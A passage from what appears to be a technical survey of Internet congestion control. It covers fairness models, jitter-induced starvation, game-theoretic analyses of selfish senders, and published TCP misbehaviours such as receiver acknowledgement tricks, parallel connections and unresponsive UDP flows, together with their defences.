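*U*(*x*) = *x*^(1−*α*) / (1 − *α*), or log *x* when *α* = 1

Here *α* is a measure of how strongly the division favours equality, unrelated to the packet count in Vegas. On the two-link network, suppose the long flow gets *x* and each short flow gets 1 − *x*. Raising the long flow's rate takes capacity from two short flows, so at the optimum *U*′(*x*) = 2*U*′(1 − *x*). This gives

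*x* = 1 / (1 + 2^(1/*α*))

| Kind of fairness | *α* | Long flow | Each short flow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum throughput | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Proportional fairness | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1.67 |
| Minimum potential delay (standard TCP, equal round-trip times) | 2 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1.59 |
| Max-min fairness | ∞ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.5 |

With *α* = 0, the long flow gets nothing, because every unit it sends displaces two units of other traffic. Max-min fairness, under which no flow can increase its rate without reducing the rate of a flow that is no faster, gives all three flows the same rate but delivers a quarter less data in total than *α* = 0.

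An allocation is proportionally fair if no change to it would make the sum of the percentage gains and losses positive. If the long flow's rate is 1/3 and each short flow's is 2/3, raising the long flow's rate by 0.01 increases it by 3% and reduces each short flow's rate by 1.5%, so the sum is zero. At the prices in the first table's last row, each of the three users pays 1, which is 1/3 × 3 for the long flow and 2/3 × 1.5 for each short flow. The long flow sends half as much as each short flow because the price per unit on its path is twice as high. Bob Briscoe later used this idea to argue for judging fairness by cost.

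With *k* links instead of two, each short flow gets *k*^(1/*α*) times the long flow's rate. For TCP over five links with equal round-trip times, the ratio is √5, so the long flow gets about 31% of each link. It got 5% in the earlier example, where its round-trip time was nine times that of the short flows.

### Why senders would follow the rule

All these results assume that senders follow the rule assigned to them and take prices as given, meaning that each sender ignores the effect of its own traffic on the price. Ignoring that effect is reasonable when there are thousands of flows, but not when there are three. The next section considers senders who anticipate their effect on the price.

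The assumption that senders follow their rule matters more. Suppose two users share a link of capacity 1, and each has the utility function log *x*. Each gets half the link, at a price of 2 per unit of capacity. If one user installs a program that behaves as though the user's utility were 9 log *x*, the price rises to 10 and that user gets nine tenths of the link. In a network that charged these prices, that user's bill would rise from 1 to 9. Low and Lapsley suggest that charging for bandwidth in this way could induce users to choose the right rates.

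Internet providers don't generally send such bills. Packet loss and delay signal the price to the sender, but nobody has to pay it. They slow the aggressive user's traffic, but they also slow the other flows on the link, and the aggressive user keeps the extra capacity. The theory shows that a common rule can lead many separate senders to the best overall division of capacity without central control, but it doesn't give any of them a reason to adopt the rule.

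Even a willing sender has to trust that others are using the same rule. *Contracts* illustrates this with a flow that sends 1 Mbit/s over a 4 Mbit/s link while other traffic uses the remaining 3 Mbit/s. The sender already has its fair share if that traffic is three flows of 1 Mbit/s each, but its fair share is 2 Mbit/s if the traffic is a single flow. Its packets and acknowledgements can have identical timing in both cases, so it can find its fair share only if the other senders respond to congestion in an agreed way.

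### Starvation when delay is noisy

Algorithms that respond to delay can keep queues shorter than algorithms that wait for loss, but they need accurate delay measurements. Round-trip times also vary for reasons unrelated to congestion. For example, a Wi-Fi device may hold acknowledgements and send them in a batch, or an operating system may be late in running a program. This variation, called jitter, can reach tens of milliseconds on Wi-Fi.

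*Starvation in End-to-End Congestion Control* (Arun, Alizadeh and Balakrishnan, 2022) proved that jitter can make a broad class of these algorithms extremely unfair. The theorem covers any deterministic algorithm under which a flow alone on a steady link uses at least some fixed fraction of the capacity and has a round-trip time that settles into a limited range. Let *δ* be an upper bound on the width of that range. If jitter can exceed 2*δ*, then for any ratio *s*, however large, two flows running the same algorithm can end up with one getting at least *s* times the throughput of the other. Arun and colleagues call this starvation.

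The proof has three steps:

1. Take an endless series of link capacities, each many times larger than the last. A flow alone on any of these links settles at some delay, and all these delays lie within a limited range. So two very different capacities must produce almost the same delay.
2. Run one flow alone on each of these two links. The flows see nearly identical delays but send at very different rates.
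3. Put both flows on one link whose capacity is the sum of the two, and use jitter to give each flow exactly the delays it had when alone. Each sender then behaves as before, so the gap between their rates never closes.

If Vegas keeps four packets of 1,500 bytes in the queue, the queueing delay is 0.5 milliseconds at 96 Mbit/s and 0.05 milliseconds at 960 Mbit/s. A 0.45-millisecond error caused by jitter can therefore change the sending rate tenfold.

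Arun and colleagues also produced large gaps in throughput between flows with working software on an emulated 120 Mbit/s link. They ran two flows of Copa, another delay-based algorithm, and gave one of them a single packet with a round-trip time of 59 milliseconds instead of 60. That flow got 8.8 Mbit/s and the other got 95. Two flows of Google's BBR with round-trip times of 40 and 80 milliseconds got 8.3 and 107 Mbit/s. Noise in the emulator kept the ratios from going much higher.

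These results show what can happen, but not how often. The theorem lets an adversary choose the jitter and the flows' starting states, and *Contracts* cites recent work suggesting that Internet flows may seldom compete for capacity at all. But the results mean that a large gap between two flows isn't proof of cheating. Arun made this point in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *Network 'Jitters' Confuse Packet-Routing Algorithms, Make Unfair Congestion Inevitable* (2022): "Extreme unfairness happens even when everybody cooperates, and it is nobody's fault."

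The theorem doesn't cover algorithms that respond to loss. In a simulation of two flows, Arun and colleagues had one receiver acknowledge only every fourth packet. The faster flow got 2.7 times the throughput of the slower one with standard TCP and 3.2 times with CUBIC. The gap stayed limited because the faster flow eventually overflowed the queue and had to slow down. Losses unrelated to congestion can still starve flows that use these algorithms.

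Arun (2022), in *Congestion control algorithms are not fair*, left open the possibility that an algorithm could avoid starvation by limiting delay without letting it settle into a narrow range. He wrote that senders using such an algorithm could share links properly without help from routers, at least where no flow is malicious.

### Contracts between rate and congestion

*Contracts* extends this analysis to other signals. A contract here is the function that relates a flow's average rate to the congestion it measures, once the flows have settled. Standard TCP's contract is its throughput formula. A contract contains the same information as a utility function, because it gives the rate a sender chooses at each level of congestion, but it shows some drawbacks that are hard to see in the utility function.

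Agarwal and colleagues proved that the shape of the contract determines four things. In the table, *s* is the congestion signal, and the figures follow from their formulas.

| | 1/√*s* (standard TCP) | 1/*s* (Vegas) | 1/*s*² (Swift, for data centres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short flow's rate divided by long flow's, on two links | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| Error in rate when noise is as large as the smallest signal | 1.4-fold | 2-fold | 4-fold |
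| Growth in the signal when one flow becomes ten | 100-fold | 10-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Range of rates when the signal can vary 200-fold | 14-fold | 200-fold | 40,000-fold |

A steeper contract handles more flows and a wider range of speeds, but it is less fair to long flows and more sensitive to noise. A designer can't optimise all four at once as long as the signal adds up along the path. If routers reported only the largest delay at any one link, fairness would no longer conflict with the other goals, but this would require changes to routers.

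The 2022 paper suggested two ways around starvation, but both fail when there are several bottlenecks. The first makes the rate fall exponentially with delay, which limits the effect of jitter over a known range of speeds. On a path with several links, the delays add up, so the long flow's rate drops far below the others'. The second applies AIMD to delay, with senders cutting their windows whenever delay passes a fixed threshold. On the two-link network, the short flows keep the delay on each link between half the threshold and the threshold. The long flow's delay is the sum of the two, which is always above the threshold, so it starves because it can never increase its window.

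Real programs often have no contract. Agarwal and colleagues tested 15 algorithms from a public collection, running several flows of the same algorithm over one link. Two hardly used the link, seven gave flows different rates even though they saw similar signals, and only six had a contract that the tests could identify. The researchers also found that an algebraic mistake had been in Linux's version of Vegas for 17 years, changing its contract on short paths.

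The same researchers, Agarwal, Arun and Seshan, then built an algorithm that avoids starvation. *FRCC* uses delay to signal how many flows share the link instead of what rate each should have. Each sender estimates the link's capacity by briefly increasing its window, then compares its own fraction of the link with the target. The target can't exceed 1, so limited jitter causes only a limited error however fast the link is. The drawback is that the delay swings by more than the jitter, which is also why the 2022 theorem doesn't apply. With four flows and 10 milliseconds of jitter, the router needs room for about 40 milliseconds of queued data. The proof of fairness rests on several simplifying assumptions, and the design doesn't yet deal with small buffers or with competing flows that run a different algorithm.

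## What happens if every sender is selfish

The algorithms in the previous section divide capacity well if every sender follows them. In 1985, Nagle asked what would happen if senders acted in their own interests. A router that serves packets in order of arrival gives the most capacity to whoever sends the most packets, so each sender can normally get more capacity by sending more. But when all senders do this, they overload the network and total throughput drops.

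Economists call this kind of problem a tragedy of the commons, and Nagle divided the possible solutions into three classes:

- **Cooperative:** everyone agrees to behave well. This works for small groups but tends to break down as they grow.
- **Authoritarian:** an authority orders everyone to behave well. This works when behaviour is easy to monitor and tends to fail when good behaviour is hard to define.
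- **Market:** someone changes the rules so that the best choice for each player is also the best for all.

A market solution in this sense doesn't need money. Nagle proposed a router that serves hosts in turn. He doubted that an authority could order hosts to behave well, because good behaviour is hard to define in terms of what an outsider can observe. A cooperative solution has the same difficulty, and it also requires somebody to apply social pressure across a network that nobody runs as a whole. Even so, the 1988 repair was largely cooperative.

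The players in this game are computers running fixed programs, but Nagle warned that a programmer may have written the strategy to get the best performance for that one computer, whatever the effect on the network. He gave the example of telephones that automatically redialled failed calls and so added to the load on a busy exchange. Some countries, including Brazil, had to ban them. He expected suppliers to tune TCP the same way once they competed for customers, and he already saw signs of this in the software of one popular workstation maker.

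### A model of the commons

Suppose *N* senders share a link with a capacity of 1. Each chooses a rate *x*, and the rates add up to *X*. Each sender's benefit is

*x*(1 − *X*)

where 1 − *X* represents the quality of service, which falls from 1 on an empty link to 0 on a full one. The senders' total benefit is *X*(1 − *X*). It is highest when they use half the link, and its value is then 1/4.

A selfish sender compares two effects of sending slightly more. Each extra unit earns 1 − *X*, but it also lowers the quality of the sender's existing traffic, which costs *x*. The sender stops when the two are equal. If all senders do this, *x* = 1 − *Nx*, so each sends 1/(*N* + 1) and the total benefit is

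*N* / (*N* + 1)²

| Senders | Total load | Total benefit | Share of the best possible | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.222 | 89% | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.083 | 33% | 3.0 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.0098 | 4% | 25.5 |

With *N* senders, the price of anarchy is (*N* + 1)²/(4*N*), or roughly *N*/4 when *N* is large. It grows because each sender ignores the harm it does to the others, which is half of all the harm it causes when there are two senders and 99% when there are a hundred.

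An agreement to share the best outcome is also harder to keep in a large group. If ten senders agree to send 0.05 each, each gets a benefit of 0.025. A sender that breaks the agreement does best by sending 0.275, which triples its benefit to 0.076 and cuts everyone else's to 0.014. Cheating raises a sender's benefit by only an eighth when there are two senders, but multiplies it 25-fold when there are a hundred. If all ten senders act selfishly, though, each ends up with 0.008, a third of what they got under the agreement.

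### A full link still delivers data

In the model, a full link is worthless. That may be nearly true for someone typing over a connection with a very long queue, but it isn't for someone downloading a file. If senders transmit twice as much as a link can carry, the router drops half the packets and the link delivers the other half at full speed.

*TCP Connection Game* (Zhang, Towsley and Gong, 2005) studies users who run standard TCP but choose how many connections to open over one bottleneck. If everyone has the same round-trip time, users get capacity in proportion to their number of connections. A user who cares only about goodput, the rate at which data gets through, always gains from opening another connection. The only equilibrium is for everyone to open as many as they can.

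The link delivers as much data at this equilibrium as it would if everyone opened one connection, so the price of anarchy is exactly 1 if total goodput is the measure of benefit. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured inefficiency by how much users have to send to get that data through. At a loss rate of *p*, filling a link of capacity *C* takes *C*/(1 − *p*) of traffic. As the number of connections grows, *p* approaches 1 and the traffic needed grows without limit, so they concluded that the price of anarchy can be arbitrarily large.

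Their equations also show that the harm grows slowly. Suppose ten users share a path that holds 100 packets, such as a 12 Mbit/s link with a round-trip time of 100 milliseconds.

| Connections per user | Loss rate | Packets sent for each one delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 1.01 |
| 10 | 13% | 1.15 |
| 100 | 33% | 1.49 |

The last row has ten connections for every packet the path can hold, so at any moment most connections are waiting for a timer to expire. Users would find such a network unpleasant, but the link would still deliver data at full capacity.

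### What a loss costs the sender

Zhang and colleagues then subtracted a penalty from each user's benefit, equal to *β* times the rate at which that user sends. The penalty could represent the user's own expense or a concern for the network, and the equations are the same either way. When round-trip times are equal, the game has a single equilibrium with a loss rate below 1 − *β*. For example, if the penalty for sending a packet is half the value of a delivered packet, users send at most two packets for each one delivered. The limit on the loss rate can fail only when there are so many users that one connection each is already too many.

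Kelly, Floyd and Shenker (2003), in *Patterns of Congestion Collapse*, let senders choose any rate they liked. (This is Tom Kelly, not the Frank Kelly of the previous section.) In the simplest version, each delivered packet is worth 1 to its sender and each lost packet costs *α*. With *n* senders on a first-in-first-out link, the loss rate at equilibrium is

*p* = 1 − *n* / ((*n* − 1)(1 + 1/*α*))

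or zero if *α* is at least *n* − 1. With ten senders, this gives a loss rate of 90% when *α* is 0.1, 44% when it is 1 and 11% when it is 4. Above 9, the senders avoid loss entirely. The link's capacity doesn't appear in the formula, so a faster link would lose the same fraction of packets. This result depends on senders valuing every extra packet equally. If their utility is logarithmic, as in some of the previous section's examples, more capacity does reduce the loss rate.

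How much a packet loss reduces a TCP sender's throughput depends on how the software recovers from it. *Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet* (Akella, Seshan and colleagues, 2002) uses analysis and simulation to study senders that choose their own AIMD constants to maximize their throughput.

Akella and colleagues found that the equilibria among greedy senders were reasonably efficient when senders used Reno, an older version of TCP, and routers dropped packets only when the queue was full. A Reno sender that loses more than a few packets from one window usually has to wait for its timer and start again, so sending too fast reduces its own throughput. With newer versions of TCP, such as those using selective acknowledgements (SACK), the equilibria were very inefficient, and they remained inefficient when routers dropped some packets before the queue filled. SACK receivers report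 which packets have arrived, so the sender can replace several lost packets without stopping. The researchers concluded that the Internet of the past could have survived greedy senders but that the Internet of 2002 was vulnerable to them.

Simulations in *Exploring Congestion Control* (2002), by Akella, Seshan and colleagues, show that losses can have little effect on a SACK sender. On a link whose capacity kept dropping for short periods, senders that halved their windows after a loss used 52% of the available capacity, while those that subtracted a constant used 96%. The researchers had chosen this pattern to favour subtraction. With another pattern, halving did slightly better, at 97% against 93%.

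A sender's choice of constants and its choice of how many connections to open lead to different results because they expose it to different penalties. A Reno sender with one aggressive connection stops completely when that connection times out. If the sender instead has ten connections that all follow the standard rules, one timeout stops only a tenth of its traffic, so it does little to restrain the sender.

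### What the router does

Routers also affect whether selfish behaviour is harmful. *Making Greed Work in Networks* (Shenker, 1995) considers users who care about delay as well as throughput. Each user chooses a sending rate, and the router's rule for serving packets determines how many of that user's packets are waiting on average. The model has no losses or retransmissions, so the only harm is delay.

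An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody could be better off without someone else being worse off. Shenker proved that selfish users of a first-in-first-out queue never reach such an outcome. For example, suppose each user's benefit is its rate, as a fraction of capacity, minus 1/25 for each of its packets waiting in the queue. His equations then give these results:

| | Load on the link | Packets in the queue | Total benefit |
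|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 80% | 4 | 0.64 |
| 10 selfish users, first in, first out | 92% | 11 | 0.48 |
| 100 selfish users, first in, first out | 95% | 20 | 0.16 |

As in the simple commons model, most of the delay a user causes falls on others. Under Shenker's alternative, Fair Share, the router gives every user a top-priority allowance equal to the slowest user's rate. The next priority level covers additional traffic up to the second-slowest user's rate, and so on. Higher-priority packets go first, so if a user raises their rate above everyone else's, the extra traffic delays only their own packets. In the example, selfish users under Fair Share choose the best possible load, no matter how many of them there are.

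Fair Share always has exactly one equilibrium, at which no user would prefer another's combination of rate and delay. It also protects users when others behave badly, because a user's queue is never longer than it would be if everyone sent at that user's rate. But Shenker also proved that no discipline in a broad class that includes both of these can guarantee a Pareto-optimal outcome when users have different preferences. Disciplines in this class never let one user's extra traffic shorten another user's queue, and they also meet a more technical condition.

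Akella and colleagues found that a router could make the equilibria of their TCP game efficient again with a mechanism based on a scheme called CHOKe. The mechanism is simpler than a separate queue for each flow, and the router doesn't have to keep records of individual flows.

Shenker preferred to rely on such routers because he thought a universal rule for senders would be a poor arrangement even if people obeyed it. A shared rule changes slowly, so it would fall behind what new applications need. He also expected widespread cheating. Many applications already bypassed TCP, and he counted opening several TCP connections at once as cheating.

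### When selfish senders have to pay

In the previous section's pricing model, each sender ignored its own effect on the price. Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, removed that assumption. Each user offers a payment and receives a share of the link equal to its share of all payments. A large user knows that bidding less will lower the price, so it holds back. At equilibrium, for every user who gets some capacity,

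*U*′(*x*) × (1 − the user's share of the link) = price

When two users each have the utility log *x*, total utility doesn't fall. Each pays half as much as they would if they took the price as given, and because both cut their payments equally, each still gets half the link.

The worst case has one large user among many tiny ones. Suppose the large user gets a benefit of 1 from the whole link and proportionally less from part of it, while the tiny users get half as much benefit from the same capacity. Giving the large user the whole link produces the highest total benefit, which is 1. Each tiny user has almost no effect on the price, so the tiny users bid until it reaches 1/2. The large user's own bids raise the price, so it stops bidding when 1 minus its share equals 1/2, which leaves it with half the link. The large user then gets a benefit of 1/2 and the others get 1/4, for a total of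 three quarters of the best possible.

Johari and Tsitsiklis proved that the loss never exceeds a quarter, however many users there are and whatever their utility functions, provided that each extra unit of capacity adds no more benefit than the one before. The same limit holds on a network where users bid separately for each link. In the commons model, by contrast, the loss approaches 100% as the group grows. The loss is smaller when users bid because they have to pay for a larger share. In the worst case, the large selfish user takes too little of the link. Internet users don't generally bid for capacity, so this limit doesn't apply to the networks they use.

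### Does selfishness cause collapse?

These results don't show that selfish senders would recreate the collapse of 1986. Much of the waste in that collapse came from needless retransmission, which didn't help the senders either. Slow start and better timers reduced it, so selfish users with good information would have wanted both. They would have had less reason to halve their window after a loss, because doing so gives up capacity that others can take.

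Selfish senders can cause the other kind of collapse, in which packets use capacity on one link before a later router drops them. Tom Kelly and colleagues call these dead packets. A single bottleneck doesn't have this problem, because its router drops packets before they use the scarce link. The loss rates of 44% or 90% in their single-link model therefore don't reduce total goodput, but the same rates can when paths cross several congested links.

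Suppose three links, each with a capacity of 1, form a ring. Three senders each use two neighbouring links, so every link carries one flow on its first hop and another on its second. Routers drop packets from each flow in proportion to how much of its traffic arrives.

| Rate of each sender | Data delivered for each sender | Share of each link carrying dead packets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0% |
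| 1 | 0.38 | 24% |
| 5 | 0.15 | 71% |
| 10 | 0.08 | 83% |

The three senders do best as a group when each sends at a rate of 0.5. If one of them then doubles its rate, its own delivered data rises to 0.57, but the total for all three falls from 1.5 to 1.33. If there is no penalty for lost data, each sender keeps gaining by sending more, and their self-interest leads to congestion collapse, in which useful throughput falls towards zero.

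The danger therefore depends on losses doing senders little harm, on many paths having more than one congested link, and on routers serving whoever sends most. Tom Kelly and colleagues found that in a symmetric ring with steady traffic, separate queues for each flow would be enough to prevent dead packets among greedy senders. But when the available capacity changes unpredictably, greedy senders may still accept regular losses, even with separate queues, because they gain more when capacity is high than they lose when it is low. Routers could in principle drop packets that have no chance of getting through, but they would need information about congestion further along each path. Kelly and colleagues considered this unrealistic in general and suggested that routers should discourage high loss rates instead.

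All these analyses look for an equilibrium, which real senders may never reach. Today a sender's main choice is often between whole algorithms, such as CUBIC and BBR. Scherrer, Perrig and Schmid (2025), in *A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition*, ran ten flows over an emulated 100 Mbit/s link and found that BBR flows took more than their proportional share, especially when in the minority. The shares also kept swinging, and models that assumed a steady state predicted them less accurately than a model that followed the flows over time.

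## Ways of taking more than TCP allows

In the previous section's games, everybody is greedy. On the real Internet, most senders followed the 1988 rules, so a sender that broke them could gain more. *Preparation for Recitation 14*, a set of MIT course notes from 2009, explains that honest senders slow down when they lose packets, and a sender that doesn't slow down takes the capacity they release. This causes more losses, so the honest senders slow down again.

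Cheating here means gaining throughput by breaking a shared rule that others follow. The faulty computer that flooded the ARPANET in 1983 broke the rule but wasn't cheating, because it gained nothing. A TCP flow that gets more throughput than its neighbours because of its short round-trip time isn't cheating, because it breaks no rule. Someone who floods a link to deny service to others isn't cheating either, because the attacker has no use for the data.

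Bugs that happen to raise throughput are harder to classify, because the packets can look the same as when the change is deliberate. Floyd noted that some programmers implement congestion avoidance badly, while a vendor might weaken it on purpose to advertise a "faster TCP". She feared that deliberate weakening would set off a spiral of increasingly aggressive software, until the Internet had effectively no congestion avoidance.

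### Receivers that mislead the sender

*TCP Congestion Control with a Misbehaving Receiver* (1999) showed that receivers such as browsers can cheat to get faster downloads, because the sender relies on their acknowledgements. In slides for the paper, Savage, Cardwell and colleagues asked why everyone didn't cheat. Senders such as web servers could easily transmit too fast, but they had an economic incentive to share. Receivers had a motive to cheat, but seemed to have no opportunity because they only receive data.

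A receiver can make the sender speed up faster by splitting its acknowledgements. In slow start, the sender adds one packet to its window for every acknowledgement of new data. TCP numbers bytes, not packets, so a receiver can acknowledge one packet in ten pieces and get ten increases. The window then grows elevenfold each round trip instead of doubling. After two round trips, a window that started at one packet has grown to 121 packets instead of 4 packets.

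A receiver can also repeat an acknowledgement. A sender treats a few repeats as a sign of a lost packet. While it recovers from the loss, it counts each further repeat as another packet that has left the network, and it may send a new one in its place. A receiver can therefore get more packets by sending false repeats.

The remaining trick is for the receiver to acknowledge data before it arrives. The sender then measures too short a round-trip time, and halving the apparent round-trip time doubles the sending rate for a given loss rate. Early acknowledgements also conceal losses. The sender doesn't slow down when a packet it has already seen acknowledged is lost, but it doesn't resend the packet either, so the receiver may be left with gaps in the file.

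Savage and colleagues found that a receiver could make a standard sender transmit arbitrarily fast and still get all its data reliably. The weaknesses were in the specification, so even a correctly written sender had them. A sender can defeat split acknowledgements on its own by counting the bytes acknowledged, as the IETF later recommended. The sender can stop the other two tricks by putting a random number in each packet and requiring the receiver to return it, but this means changing the software at both ends.

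Six years later, Sherwood, Bhattacharjee and Braud (2005), in *Misbehaving TCP Receivers Can Cause Internet-Wide Congestion Collapse*, studied early acknowledgements purely as a means of attack. A 40-byte acknowledgement can release a whole window of data, so an attacker who sends early acknowledgements to many servers can fill links that are much faster than the attacker's own. Sherwood and colleagues calculated that the servers could send up to 1,683 times as much traffic as the attacker with ordinary settings, and over 30 million times as much in the worst case. They estimated that one attacker on a 56 kbit/s modem could cause about 9 megabytes a second of traffic with ordinary settings, though the ratio of 1,683 would give nearly 12.

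Sherwood and colleagues demonstrated the attack in simulation and against a server across a real network. Their claim about the whole Internet is an extrapolation. They calculated that five attackers on 45 Mbit/s lines could match the peak traffic of the Slammer worm. Slammer had filled many access links but had not brought down the core of the Internet, and the researchers acknowledged that nobody knew how much traffic would bring it down.

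Their defence requires changes only to servers. The server occasionally leaves out a packet on purpose. An honest receiver reports the gap, so if the server gets an acknowledgement for the missing packet, it can tell that the receiver is cheating.

According to an IETF draft on cheating receivers, self-interest is a likelier motive than attack, because a receiver can greatly speed up its own downloads without the sender's cooperation. Even so, ordinary browsers don't seem to have widely adopted these tricks. One likely reason is that the tricks require changes to the operating system's TCP code, while a browser can get a similar benefit by opening more connections. Some newer protocols would make cheating easier. Kuzmanovic and Knightly (2007), in *Receiver-centric congestion control with a misbehaving receiver*, studied versions of TCP that give receivers the main congestion control functions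 to make use of information only receivers have, but receivers also have a stronger motive than senders to cheat.

### Opening more connections

TCP divides a link's capacity among connections, not users. Suppose ten users share a 100 Mbit/s link, all with the same round-trip time and plenty to download. If each opens one connection, each gets 10 Mbit/s. If one user opens more, the shares change as follows.

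| Connections opened by one user | That user's rate (Mbit/s) | Each other user's rate (Mbit/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 18.2 | 9.1 |
| 6 | 40 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 52.6 | 5.3 |

Every connection in the last row follows the 1988 rules. But when one of the ten loses a packet and halves its window, the user's total rate falls by only 5%.

Whether using ten connections is cheating depends on whether the rule applies to each connection or to all of them together. A router that checks each connection separately would find ten TCP-friendly flows. Floyd quoted an earlier suggestion that all traffic between one source and one destination should usually count as a single flow. The ten connections together would then be far too aggressive. She added that the choice was partly a policy question for the IETF to settle.

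In the late 1990s, the HTTP/1.1 standard, which governs how browsers request pages, recommended that a browser keep no more than two connections open to any server. Web sites and browsers found ways around this limit. Some sites spread their images over several host names, because browsers counted connections to each name separately. Others deliberately answered in the older HTTP/1.0, because some browsers opened four connections to servers that used it.

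In March 2008, Mark Nottingham asked the IETF's HTTP working group whether to raise the limit to four. Lawrence (2008), a program manager for Internet Explorer at Microsoft, replied that version 8 had already raised its default to six for users without a modem. He reported that Firefox kept to two until a request had waited about ten seconds, when it could open up to eight, and that Opera opened eight by default. Sylvain, a developer who ran a small test that year, measured only four for Opera. Either way, some browsers had passed the limit before Microsoft did.

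In a comment under Souders's *IE8 speeds things up* (2008), Tino Zijdel complained that Microsoft had cut the discussion short by acting before the group could amend the standard. He didn't object to a higher limit in itself.

Microsoft's *AJAX*, a page for web developers, justified the change on the grounds that broadband had become common, servers had improved, and setting up the connection and sending the request took most of the time needed to fetch a small object. Internet Explorer 8 kept the limit of two on dial-up lines, where extra connections were more likely to cause congestion.

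Ryan Breen found that going from two connections to six improved a sample page's load time by more than 40% (*Website Optimization*, Figure 9-2). But in a vendor's own test, Merrill found that an Apache web server met its performance targets for 60% fewer users when all of them had the new browsers, because they reached the server's fixed limit on connections sooner.

Six connections became normal. Documentation from the software company DiffusionData lists six for Firefox and Chrome, and 13 for Internet Explorer 11. In 2014, the IETF dropped the fixed limit from the HTTP standard and only asked browsers to be conservative. A year later, HTTP/2 let a browser make many requests at once over a single connection, which removed much of the reason for opening six.

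On a link with room to spare, a browser that opens six connections instead of two mostly saves waiting time and takes nothing from other users. If a page has 30 small images and each takes one round trip to fetch, two connections need 15 round trips and six need five. On a full link, the extra connections take capacity from other users. A long download over one connection would get a third of the link against two busy browser connections, but only a seventh against six. In 2008, a browser with six connections on a full link therefore fitted the definition of cheating, at least for anyone who treated the recommendation as the shared rule. After 2014, it no longer did, although the effect on other users was the same.

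Download managers split a large file into parts and fetch them at the same time over separate connections. Large files take long enough to fetch that connection set-up time matters little, so on a full link most of the gain comes at the expense of other users. Philip, Seshan and colleagues report in *Congestion Safety Audits for Internet Services* that the file-sharing service Mega does this, and that it often left competing services less than a tenth of an equal share in their group's 2024 tests. They call this a lack of basic diligence. But they know of no public dispute between companies over such behaviour, and suggest that this may be because the few operators that dominate Internet traffic have so far shown some commitment to sharing.

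### Flows that ignore loss

Some programs don't use TCP. Live audio and video often run over the User Datagram Protocol (UDP), which sends packets without acknowledgements and leaves congestion control to the application. An application without congestion control produces an unresponsive flow, which doesn't slow down when the network drops or marks its packets.

Floyd and Fall (1999), in *Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet*, simulated three TCP flows and one UDP flow sharing a 1.5 Mbit/s link. The UDP flow sent at a constant rate within each run, and they raised that rate between runs, up to 2 Mbit/s. When the rest of the UDP flow's path was fast, it took nearly as much of the link as its sending rate could fill, and the TCP flows backed off until they got almost nothing. In this simplest form of cheating, the link is shared very unequally but still delivers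 useful data at nearly full capacity.

They then slowed the last link on the UDP flow's path to 128 kbit/s, about 9% of the shared link's capacity. The next router now dropped most UDP packets after they had crossed the shared link. Floyd published the figures as percentages of the shared link's capacity. The total includes the 8.4% that the UDP flow delivered in each of these runs.

| UDP sending rate | TCP data delivered | Total delivered |
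|---|---|---|
| 8.8 | 87.1 | 95.5 |
| 26.3 | 64.5 | 72.8 |
| 52.6 | 38.1 | 46.4 |
| 105.2 | 3.4 | 11.8 |
| 131.5 | 2.4 | 10.7 |

This is congestion collapse from undelivered packets, the same waste that Tom Kelly and colleagues modelled in their ring of links. In 1999, Floyd and Fall considered it the largest unresolved danger of congestion collapse. Unlike the collapse Nagle described, it ends as soon as the load falls. The UDP sender delivers 8.4% of the link's capacity whether it sends at 8.8% or 131.5% of that capacity. By the definition above, the sender is wasteful but isn't cheating, because it gains nothing by sending faster.

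A router that served the four flows in turn held the UDP flow to a quarter of the shared link and prevented most of the loss. This helped less as the number of unresponsive flows grew. With three UDP flows and one TCP flow, the shared link delivered 10% of its capacity under first-in-first-out service and 35% when the router took turns. Taking turns protected the TCP flow's quarter of the link, but it couldn't make the rest useful because the UDP senders ignored loss. Together, the three UDP flows could deliver only the 9% that fitted through the slow link.

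In a 1998 draft of the paper, Floyd and Fall described flows that took more than TCP allows as "stealing" bandwidth and wanted routers to detect and restrict them. In a 2000 document that the IETF issued as a best current practice, Floyd wrote that continued congestion control was critical to the Internet's stability. She added that much of the growing traffic outside TCP had neither congestion control nor reserved capacity.

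Engineers disagreed about how serious this was. In 2005, members of a research mailing list argued over whether the Internet telephone service Skype could cause a collapse. Reed (2005) pointed out in *Skype and congestion collapse* that other streaming services already put a heavier load on the network, so if Skype's traffic could cause a collapse, one would already have happened. He also asked for evidence that Skype ignored congestion. Michael Welzl, whose message Reed quoted, had tested the streaming program RealVideo and found that it eventually reduced its rate, though in a strange way. Christian Huitema of Microsoft thought that an application could use basically as much bandwidth as it liked, because a well-designed network should remain stable even if every user is selfish. Skype used only tens of kilobits a second, so a single call could do little damage.

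Some researchers have also questioned whether ignoring loss has to be wasteful. *The Role of End-to-End Congestion Control* reports simulations in which aggressive senders get close to the best possible throughput in a wide variety of networks by using erasure coding, which adds extra packets from which the receiver can rebuild lost ones. Floyd had warned that sending more extra packets as losses rise would be even more destructive than sending at a constant rate. The simulations show that this isn't true of every network and coding method, but they don't show that applications could safely combine aggressive sending with erasure coding on the existing Internet.

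### Sending more in the first round trip

Slow start originally allowed a new connection one packet in its first round trip. Many web transfers are so short that they finish before a loss has told the sender anything about the path, so this initial window largely determines how long they take. If the window doubles each round trip and nothing is lost, a response of 50 packets takes this long:

| Initial window (packets) | Round trips |
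|---|---|
| 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 3 |
| 50 | 1 |

On a path with a round-trip time of 100 milliseconds, starting with ten packets instead of one saves 0.3 seconds. But the sender transmits the larger burst before it has any information about the path, and Floyd was concerned about the effect of an overly aggressive start on other flows.

The IETF later allowed an initial window of up to four packets, depending on their size. Google, which had many short responses to deliver, argued for ten. Linux adopted ten in 2011, and the IETF published it as an experimental standard in 2013. Again, common practice changed before the written rule, though this time Google had proposed the change to the IETF first. The larger window risked the most delay for users with slow lines, which take longer to carry a burst of packets. A browser that opens six connections, each with an initial window of ten, can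 receive 60 packets at once. At 1,500 bytes each, these occupy a 10 Mbit/s link for 72 milliseconds, but would have occupied the 56 kbit/s lines of 1986 for almost 13 seconds.

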